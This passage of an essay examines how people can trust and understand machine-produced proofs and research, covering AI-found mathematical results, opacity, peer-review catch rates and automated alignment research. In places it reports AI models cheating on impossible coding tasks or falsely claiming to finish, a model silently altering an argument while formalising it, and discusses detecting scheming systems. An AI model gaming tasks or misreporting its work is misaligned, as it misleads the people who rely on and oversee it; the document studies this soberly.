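We can also use the picture to find the squares. We start from the cross and alternately turn the sails and recut the outline. For 13, this leads from (1, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 1) and then to (3, 1, 1), which has square sails. The sequence can end only at a windmill that one of the two moves leaves unchanged. Recutting leaves only the cross unchanged, and the sequence has already moved on from there, so it must end at a windmill with square sails. As with the odd numbers, a reader with enough practice could get all this from the formulas alone.

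### What mathematicians want besides correctness

In *Science and Method*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means confirming each step in turn. He wrote that for some people it does, but that most also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another." As long as the steps seem arbitrary to them, they do not think they have understood the proof.

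Poincaré saw a use for checking without understanding. According to Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Poincaré imagined feeding the axioms of geometry to a reasoning machine. He thought this would be deadly for teaching, but that it would show whether the list of axioms was complete. The machine would have no intuition, so it could not rely on an unstated axiom the way people do without noticing.

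The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad has tried to say what understanding a proof consists of by listing abilities, much as Alison Hills did for understanding why something is so. Gupta and Pruthi apply three of them to Zagier's proof, and the windmills help with each:

- *Pick out the key step.* From the formulas, it looks like routine algebra that the rule undoes itself. In the picture this is the central idea, since an outline has only two ways of being cut.
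- *Motivate the proof.* We want to solve x² + 4y² = p, which may look impossible at first. Allowing the sails to be rectangles gives x² + 4yz = p, which always has the solution (1, 1, k), and then we can count.
- *Give an overview.* The proof pairs off the windmills in two ways. The first shows that their number is odd, and the second then has to leave one without a partner.

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, thought that mathematicians work to gain such abilities. In a 1994 essay, which Weatherall and Wolfson quote, he wrote that the dispute over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem came from people's wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He also described beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they did not want a list of answers.

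### Is formal correctness enough?

Many philosophers and mathematicians hold what Weatherall and Wolfson call the Standard View, that an ordinary written proof succeeds because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson reply that formal correctness is not enough to give a proof *epistemic value*, by which they mean fitness for the purposes mathematicians use proofs for. A correct proof may establish something that interests nobody. It may also fail to help anyone understand the structures it is about, and they consider such help necessary for epistemic value.

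Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that formal correctness is not necessary. In the 1890s Poincaré published a long paper, full of errors, that founded algebraic topology. One of his mistakes was to claim that every closed three-dimensional space that shares a certain count of holes with the sphere is itself a sphere. He then found one that is not, which led him to the question now known as the Poincaré conjecture. Work related to it earned three Fields Medals and the offer of a fourth. Weatherall and Wolfson admit that the mistaken argument did not justify its conclusion, but they think it did more for mathematics than many correct proofs.

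The best reply is that the Standard View was only ever about justification. Avigad agrees that mathematicians value understanding highly, and adds that the features that make a proof understandable also help readers judge whether a formal proof exists, so understanding and justification support each other. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that some versions of the Standard View are compatible with their own view, but they insist that logicians designed formal systems to match the reasoning mathematicians already trusted, so a formal proof cannot be what made that reasoning good.

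The reply is right about justification. Someone who has checked every line of Zagier's proof knows that Fermat was right, even if she has never seen the windmill picture of it. Weatherall and Wolfson are right that she still lacks something mathematicians want, but they go too far when they write that a proof no human can understand does not contribute to mathematicians' work at all. They concede that knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others. A disproof can also stop people from spending years on a false conjecture.

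### Erdős's unit-distance problem

In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced such a disproof. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His own best arrangement was a square grid, where the distance between two points is √(a² + b²) for whole numbers a and b. He needed a number that is a sum of two squares in many ways, and multiplying primes of the form 4k + 1 produces one. For example,

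65 = 5 × 13 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4²

From a point inside a large grid, sixteen steps of length √65 lead to other grid points. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes each of these steps a unit distance. By replacing 65 = 5 × 13 with larger products, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at unit distance among n points, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that the extra part must always shrink to zero, however the points are arranged, and most experts agreed.

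The model's proof shows that it need not. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain how. Instead of the grid, the construction uses number systems of higher and higher dimension f, each containing many elements of size exactly 1, and projects a piece of each one onto the plane. For fixed numbers a > b > 1, this gives

number of points: n ≤ bᶠ

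number of unit distances ≥ ½aᶠ ≥ ½n^(log a / log b)

Since a is larger than b, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. In their version that amount is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed amount above 1 is enough to refute the conjecture.

Several groups checked the result. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians, including the number theorist Daniel Litt, to examine the proof before announcing the result. Litt and eight others then wrote a short version that people can follow. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean proof that assumes two older theorems. The team compared its statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand. A second, independent Lean proof relies on the same two theorems.

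Mathematicians also learned from the argument. Will Sawin simplified the proof by seeing that one prime was enough where the model had used many. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is part of a further effort to increase the exponent. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether people now understand discrete geometry better, and gave a qualified yes. The result shows that deep number theory bears on such questions more than anyone had suspected, but it adds no powerful new geometric tools, as a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

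Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, something he had never thought of doing. He guesses that the series would be fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature. A short series would also help explain why people could digest the proof so quickly.

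### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow with finite energy could speed up without limit in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together, and another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean.

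The written proof is 166 pages long, and the Lean version is 616,000 lines by Gamburd's count. Gamburd wrote later that month that no human was publicly known to have read the whole text. Mathematicians nevertheless tended to believe the result. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

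The Lean check does not cover the 166 pages themselves. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but factorises the polynomial incorrectly as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but the check did not confirm the person's argument.

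Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the text of OpenAI's proof and the Lean version. One lemma in the text bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, because it sums a different series. Elsewhere the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the mismatch in the lemma is no sign of an error, because the series in the text does converge. But a mathematician who studies the text to learn why the flow breaks down cannot assume that Lean has checked its reasoning.

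So far, few people have learned much from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained to NPR that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Both complaints concern abilities on Avigad's list.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related equations, also with AI tools. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Buckmaster told NPR that their paper was not well written either, because OpenAI's announcement had forced them to rush it out, but that its introduction contained all the key ideas. At least two people understood their argument well enough to explain it, whereas OpenAI's proof came with no human author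 who could do the same. Since both efforts used AI, its use alone does not account for this difference.

### Explanation later, or not at all

One reasonable response is to accept the result and wait for the explanation. Seventeen years passed between Zagier's sentence and Spivak's windmills, and nobody would have been better off without the proof in the meantime. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Gamburd describes a test, proposed by Gowers in August, of whether a machine can find methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. The windmills made Zagier's rule seem natural. A few weeks were not long enough to find out whether anyone could do the same for the 166-page proof.

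Other mathematicians fear that a growing stock of proofs nobody understands would weaken the subject. Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medallist, warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson discuss an older version of this worry. The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true, and thought it would be a disaster because mathematicians invent their concepts and methods while searching for proofs. The history of the Poincaré conjecture is good evidence that they do. If machines do the searching, people will get those concepts only if someone can extract them from the result.

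Mathematicians may also have less reason to explain a machine's proof. Thurston argued that mathematicians slow their own progress when they give too much credit for proving theorems and too little for helping others understand. Under such a system, someone who spends two years making a machine's proof readable gets little credit, because the theorem has already been proved.

The unit-distance proof supports those who are willing to wait, but it was a single result on a famous problem, and nine mathematicians wrote about it. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results at once. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If each manuscript needed nine readers, the collection would need about 6,500 readers. Somebody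 has to read enough of the manuscripts to find out which results deserve that much attention, and many may not.

Gamburd expects worse, with proofs so long and tangled that nobody could understand them in a lifetime. He argues that training models to satisfy a proof checker does not reward readability. He exaggerates when he writes that until September 2026 mathematicians understood everything they had certified, apart from a few disputed cases. Ten years earlier, the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples had established a result without giving a readable reason for it. But if proofs like that become common, patience may not be enough to understand them. Mathematicians would have to find shorter proofs, which may not exist for some theorems.

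## Relying on results that cannot be checked one by one

The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands. But most answers outside mathematics come with nothing a program could check, so anyone who wants to use such an answer has to judge its source.

Long before AI, scientists relied on results they could not check themselves. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig described a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. None of them knew enough to do the whole experiment alone, so each accepted most of the result on the word of the others. Hardwig concluded that relying on someone else can be more rational than thinking for oneself. A physicist who insisted on checking everything would never finish, and she would do worse than her colleagues on the parts she understood badly. In his view, either each author knows the result without having most of the evidence for it, or only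 the group knows it.

Hardwig later argued that the people we rely on must be competent, careful, truthful and realistic about the limits of their knowledge. Most readers cannot check these qualities directly either, so they count on universities to train people, on penalties to deter fraud, and on other experts to object when a result looks wrong.

### Competence, honesty and the chance to object

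An examiner can infer a lot about a student from a few questions, because human abilities come in familiar combinations. Someone who can defend a thesis on fluid flow can also read a graph. People know much less about which abilities go together in machines, so they have to measure a machine's competence separately for each kind of task. Where they can, the evidence may be better than for most human experts. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 competition, the organisers gave it the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters had worked out but not yet published, and most of its predictions came close to the experimental results.

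Honesty is harder to attribute to a program. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that most accounts of collaborative science require trust between people who can answer for what they do, not just reliance. A program cannot answer for what it does, and in Koskinen's view its developers and users cannot fully do so on its behalf, because they do not know what produced a given output. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that they must know a system's inner workings to take responsibility for it. *Of Opaque Oracles* goes further, using AlphaFold2 to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without this kind of trust.

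Koskinen's critics seem right about AlphaFold2. A biologist who publishes one of its predictions can take responsibility for using it on a kind of protein that others have tested it on. Koskinen's worry has more force when no such tests exist, because then nobody can vouch for the answer.

Some dishonest behaviour can also be measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These tasks were extreme, and there is less occasion for cheating or false claims when a model can do what its user wants. But people who cannot check an answer have often asked for something difficult, which the model may be unable to do.

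Other experts can object only if they look at the work and do not share its mistakes. Human scientists fall short here too. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a study that requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* could reproduce the results of only 26 per cent. A second AI system will look at anything its user gives it, but it may have learned from the same data as the first. The same paper reports that a panel of nine AI judges made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between its errors, a standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n is

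n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are worth two independent votes when the correlation between them, ρ, is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a million judges would be worth fewer than three.

### Opacity and reliability

Philosophers call a process *epistemically opaque* when its user does not know everything that bears on whether its output is right. Florian Boge describes three grades of opacity, which he and Paul Grünke developed from the work of Paul Humphreys:

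- A process is *opaque* to someone who does not know all the relevant elements.
- It is *essentially opaque* to someone who cannot know them all.
- It is *fundamentally opaque* if nobody can know them all.

A pocket calculator is opaque to most of its users, although they could learn how it works. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples must remain opaque to any human reader because it is too long to read in a lifetime, even though each line follows a simple rule. People can print out every number in a trained neural network and still be unable to say what rule those numbers implement.

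In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in believing the output of an opaque computer simulation. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the older idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people could rightly trust their eyes before anyone knew how the retina works. To judge whether a simulation is reliable, Durán and Formanek look at tests of the code, comparisons with measurements, agreement between different models, the method's past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

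AlphaFold2 fits this view well, but accepting it means allowing that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that a prediction counts as scientific knowledge only if it follows from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third. It draws on Alexander Bird's account, which does not require any individual to hold the knowledge, much like Hardwig's suggestion that only the group knows.

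A standard objection to reliabilism is that it does not settle which process has to be reliable. A weather program may be right 95 per cent of the time overall, 80 per cent of the time about storms and half the time about storms on one coast. All three figures apply to a forecast of a storm on that coast. The last is the most relevant, but it may rest on only four storms, and for a new kind of question there may be no figure.

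Eamon Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that their grounds differ from those for trusting either an instrument or an expert. Engineers know why the mercury in a thermometer rises, so they know without having to collect wrong readings that it will stop working at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Nobody has a comparable theory of a large neural network, so trust in it has to rest almost entirely on its track record.

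### Can a computer's word give mathematical knowledge?

The problem is easiest to see in mathematics, where a person might hope to know something *a priori*, by reasoning alone. After Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by computer, Thomas Tymoczko argued that nobody could know the theorem *a priori*, because believing it meant assuming that carefully written programs are reliable, and only experience can support that assumption.

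Tyler Burge replied by comparing the program to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember that she proved a lemma that morning. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, rather than first testing her memory and then inferring that the lemma is probably true. She is entitled to do this unless she has reason to think her memory is at fault. Burge thought Appel and Haken were entitled to rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out reasoning that they understood and could have done themselves with enough time.

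Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept this argument but think it does not extend to AI. Their reason comes from Burge, who imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, others have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but they are not relying on reasoning they understand. Duede and Davey do not count the resulting belief as mathematical knowledge, whether the claim comes from the genius or from a neural network that reports a theorem. If the network also writes out a formal proof, however, people can run a proof checker that works as they would, and so know the theorem a priori even if the proof is far too long to read.

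Both arguments depend on who is using the program. Appel and Haken understood theirs, but someone who cannot read code has to take their word for what it does, as Hardwig's physicists did. Trust in a computer chip may also never be independent of experience. But the difference between the two kinds of program matters even to someone who doesn't care about the label "a priori".

Duede and Davey imagine a network that learns to tell whether four colours are enough to colour the dots of a graph (a set of dots joined by lines) so that joined dots always have different colours. It has never made a mistake in tests, and it now reports that four colours are enough for all of Appel and Haken's cases. These cases are all *planar*, meaning they can be drawn without any lines crossing. If the four colour theorem were false, some planar graph would need five colours. Nobody has found such a graph, so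 the tests could not have included one. A network that had learned to answer "yes" to every planar graph would have passed them all, and would also answer "yes" to a counterexample. Appel and Haken's program avoids this weakness because it looks for an actual colouring of each graph.

### What a track record and an imperfect check can show

After n independent checks without an error, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. For a program that passes 300 random tests, that limit is about 1 per cent. If one of the 300 answers turns out to be wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

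The checks have to be independent. If the 300 questions are ten variations on each of 30 problems, and the machine tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, they tell us little more than 30 questions would, and the limit is nearly 10 per cent. The questions also have to resemble those that people will go on to ask. Suppose that one question in ten is of a new kind, on which the machine is wrong half the time. Even if its error rate on the familiar kind is only 1 per cent, its overall rate is

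0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

More tests of the familiar kind would hardly reduce this figure.

Many answers also go through some check before anyone uses them, such as a review by an expert. Let w be the share of the source's answers that are wrong and c the share of wrong answers that the check catches. If the check passes every right answer, then the share of wrong answers among those that pass is

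w(1 − c) / (1 − w + w(1 − c))

Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong and the check catches 8 of them. Then 92 answers pass, and 2 of those, or about 2 per cent, are wrong. Now suppose a developer has trained the machine by rewarding it whenever an answer passes. If 10 answers in 100 are still wrong but the check catches only 2 of them, then 98 pass, and 8 of those, or about 8 per cent, are wrong.

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught | Passed answers that are wrong |
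|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 20% | 88% |

The lower half of the table describes questions so hard that the machine usually gets them wrong. On these questions, a check that works well on easier ones passes more wrong answers than right ones, even though it spots errors just as well as before. This matters because people are most likely to want a machine's help with questions they find hard.

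A lower catch rate does no harm by itself. If training taught the machine to answer correctly in the eight cases where the check used to catch its errors, and changed nothing else, the check would catch neither of the two remaining errors, but still only 2 per cent of the passed answers would be wrong. Training does harm if it replaces errors people notice with errors they overlook. This is more likely when the machine cannot find the right answer but can find one that looks right.

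### How many errors reviewers catch

Experiments on peer review suggest realistic values for c. In one, the medical journal *BMJ* sent its reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors inserted by the experimenters. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 errors, depending on the paper, which is about 30 per cent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* gives a range of a quarter to a third across several such trials, with little improvement from training. If 10 per cent of papers contained one serious error and reviewers caught 30 per cent of those errors, about 7 per cent of the papers that passed would still be wrong.

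AI reviewers vary much more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. In all seven that no system found, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test with about 180 errors in each of two fields. Two openly available systems built to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3 per cent of the errors, even in their own field. The strongest system caught about 70 per cent of the errors in astrophysics.

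These results do not show that the best AI reviewers are better than people, since the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would have caught every error. His pooled figure has the same limitation. Adding reviewers can catch more errors even if they often agree, because only one needs to point out an error, but each extra reviewer can also add mistaken objections.

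Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how often reviewers' criticisms were mistaken. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some made by the original human reviewers and some by three AI systems. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper. On average, 92 per cent of the best reviewer's criticisms were correct, compared with 79 per cent of the worst reviewer's and 82 to 86 per cent of the AI systems'. The AI systems' correct criticisms tended to be more important, and GPT-5.2 did better than the best human reviewer on a measure that combined correctness, importance and evidence.

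Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21 per cent of comparisons, against 3 per cent for two human reviewers, so a panel of only AI reviewers would bring fewer points of view. Two scientists judging the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86 per cent of the time, but on how important it was only 60 per cent of the time, so their judgements were fallible too. The study does not cover errors that every reviewer missed.

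Authors who try to fool a reviewer can succeed much more often than these averages suggest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers, depending on the method of deception. At worst, then, the reviewers caught 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent in the table.

Sometimes the evidence of an error is not in the paper. If an AI system tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the system writes up only that one, a reader of the paper sees a sound experiment with a good result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect this and three other faults in the output of automated research systems. They did little better than chance from the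 paper alone. Their accuracy rose from 54 to 82 per cent when they had the system's code and the logs of everything it had tried, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* Anyone relying on machine-made research should therefore ask for the code and logs as well as the paper.

### Is evaluating research easier than producing it?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking a good idea is much easier than coming up with it. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could tell good AI-generated safety research from bad.

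Ordinary experience supports Christiano's view. Engineers often recognise a better design that they would never have thought of, and mathematicians understood the disproof of Erdős's conjecture within weeks, after failing for 80 years to find one. Reviewers can also run further experiments, ask for a clearer version, use another machine to look for flaws, and reject whatever they still cannot follow. If they can reliably recognise small improvements, they do not need to judge a whole new theory at once.

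John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks this impression comes from problems with unusually clear answers. Someone buying a refrigerator wants the one that will suit her best over the years, but she cannot write down a test for that. A proof that a certain model is best would not help, because she could not tell whether its assumptions about her were right. In another of his examples, a hundred people each make one part of an expensive product, and the product fails. Even with hindsight, someone who made one part may not know whether he did his job properly.

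Some things are also easier to produce than to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Checking can be harder because the checker has to deal with whatever program she is given, whereas the writer can keep to methods she understands. Many programmers find it easier to write their own code than to make sure someone else's has no security holes.

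The theory of NP problems applies only once someone has stated a problem exactly, which nobody can do for the refrigerator, so it does not settle the dispute. Christiano's claim also has a gap that matters more here. A given person may find it easier to judge research than to produce it, but with a powerful machine, the person judges and the machine produces. If the machine is capable enough, she can be unable to judge its work, even though producing it would be harder still for her. The *BMJ* reviewers probably found it easier to review a trial than to run one, and they still missed most of the errors.

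A reviewer who rejects everything she does not understand will throw away some correct work, perhaps including the most valuable, but that is safer than accepting work blindly. She can still be misled by wrong arguments that she thinks she understands. Christiano and Wentworth could both accept a measurement of how often this happens, especially after training has selected for arguments that reviewers like.

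### Two AI-written papers and their judges

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge AI-written answers to questions that the experts had already spent months on. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a table of data has become unlike the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for computing, and web access. It could not look up the researchers' findings because they were not yet public. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

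The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing hard to follow.

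AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. This fits Christiano's view, since the same model could identify faults that it could not repair. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a program that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewing program was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

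Other AI reviewers show how much the choice of judge matters. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that papers by a system called The AI Scientist come close to the standard of a conference workshop, but the judge was the project's own automated reviewer. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer recommended 76 per cent of the papers that one conference had accepted, and 52 per cent of those it had rejected. The conference accepted about 32 per cent of submissions, so a recommendation raised the chance that a paper was among them only to

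0.32 × 0.76 / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) = 41%

The conference's decisions are an imperfect standard too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, which makes it less likely that they came from one model or its software. The team plans further tests with newer models, and the result may not hold for those.

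The study has a different limit as evidence about judges. The graders had already worked on the questions themselves and were grading papers with obvious faults. Someone who needs a machine's answer usually has no answer of her own to compare it with, and the errors that should worry her are not obvious.

### Handing over alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Many researchers hope that AI agents will do more and more of it, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten kinds of failure that existing tests can measure, but warns that this progress may not carry over to research that is open-ended and hard to supervise.

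Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the plan could fail at the part that is hard to supervise, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. People will eventually have to decide whether the next system is *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They cannot give it the power to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to judge from indirect evidence. Training agents for human approval could leave mainly the errors that reviewers overlook. The agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the system being tested.

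Correct results can also mislead when people combine them. Suppose ten papers all report no scheming, and each had a 50 per cent chance of missing it if it was there. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is (1/2)¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and would all miss the scheming if that theory were false. If the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10 per cent, however many more papers rely on the same theory.

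In most of science, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible ether, and the error did little harm before experiments and Einstein's theory corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not be able to correct its errors in time, because the first clear sign of one could be a dangerous system already in use. This is a strong reason to demand a higher catch rate than in other fields, but it does not show that the catch rate will be low. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI-written research are fairly easy to find.

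They propose to measure it on questions that experts can answer but other people cannot. Researchers could give non-experts help, such as a debate between two AI systems, and see how often their verdicts on an agent's work match those of the experts. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with AI assistance. Such experiments would show how well people can judge work by someone who knows more than they do. If a machine reasoned better than every expert, nobody could supply the correct verdicts, so people would have to assume that the rate measured in these experiments still held.

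## Judging a machine's explanation of its own result

Someone who cannot check a machine's answer can still ask the machine to explain it. The explanation will usually be fluent, but fluency is weak evidence that it is good. It can be judged separately on whether it is correct, whether it is *faithful* (meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer), and whether it enables the reader to tell right answers from wrong ones.

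### Correct, faithful and useful explanations

Suppose a pupil asks a program whether 7,371 is a multiple of 9, and it outputs "yes". This is correct, since 9 × 819 = 7,371, but the program outputs "yes" for every number that ends in 1. Here are three explanations it might print.

- "10 is congruent to 1 modulo 9, so every number is congruent to the sum of its digits." This is correct, but it has nothing to do with how the program got the answer. The pupil does not know what "congruent" means, so she cannot use it either.
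- "The number ends in 1, and numbers that end in 1 are multiples of 9." This is faithful and false. If the pupil believes it, she will think that 11 is a multiple of 9.
- "Add up the digits. If the total is a multiple of 9, so is the number, because 9 is a square." The reason is false and the program did nothing of the kind, but the digit test works, so the pupil can now catch the program's mistakes. She will go wrong only if she trusts the reason and tries the test on 4, which is also a square. The digits of 13 add up to 4, and 13 is not a multiple of 4.

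For a reader who knows modular arithmetic, the explanation about congruence amounts to a proof, and the program's bad habit does not weaken it. A valid proof written after the fact supports its theorem no matter how anyone found the theorem, as with Cole's two factors.

Faithfulness matters when an explanation falls short of a proof. Suppose the pneumonia model had given a written explanation that attributed a patient's low risk rating to her youth and normal blood pressure. Both facts might be true, and both might lower her risk. But if the rating was low because of her asthma, the doctor would not see the one reason that should have worried him. Faithfulness also matters when deciding whether to trust the program's next answer. A pupil who learns about the program's bad habit will stop trusting it on 11, even if its proof about 7,371 is perfect.

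Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a model's output *legible* if people can tell from it whether the solution is correct, however the model arrived at it. A reader can have a legible solution without an account of the model's reasoning, or the reverse.

### How well readers judge their own understanding

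Readers have to decide whether an explanation has helped them, and people are poor judges of this. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that they lowered their ratings of their initial understanding along the way, and that many were shocked at how little they had known. Keil calls this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an estimate from two of the original studies that puts the effect at about half a standard deviation. People judged their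 knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta much more accurately.

It is less clear what the drop in ratings measures. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six, including the five people had not explained. In further experiments, which added a comparison group that only copied out a text, people thought they knew less about how snow forms after trying to explain how a zip works. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a general loss of confidence. Meyers and colleagues also point out that first ratings on subjective scales are often higher than later ones, even when nothing happens in between. So a reader who feels less sure after trying to explain something has not necessarily found a gap in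 their understanding, and getting a question about the mechanism wrong is better evidence of one.

A machine's explanation could easily make the illusion worse. Ylikoski reports Keil's suggestion that people confuse what they have in their heads with what they can read off an object in front of them, and a clear explanation on a screen is such an object. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. Education does not remove the problem. In a study that Gaviria and Corredor mention, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics.

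### Better decisions or only more agreement

Instead of asking readers how well they understand, experimenters can measure whether explanations improve their decisions. Suppose an AI system is right on a share r of questions. Let a be the share of its right answers that people accept, and e the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. Then

people's accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × e

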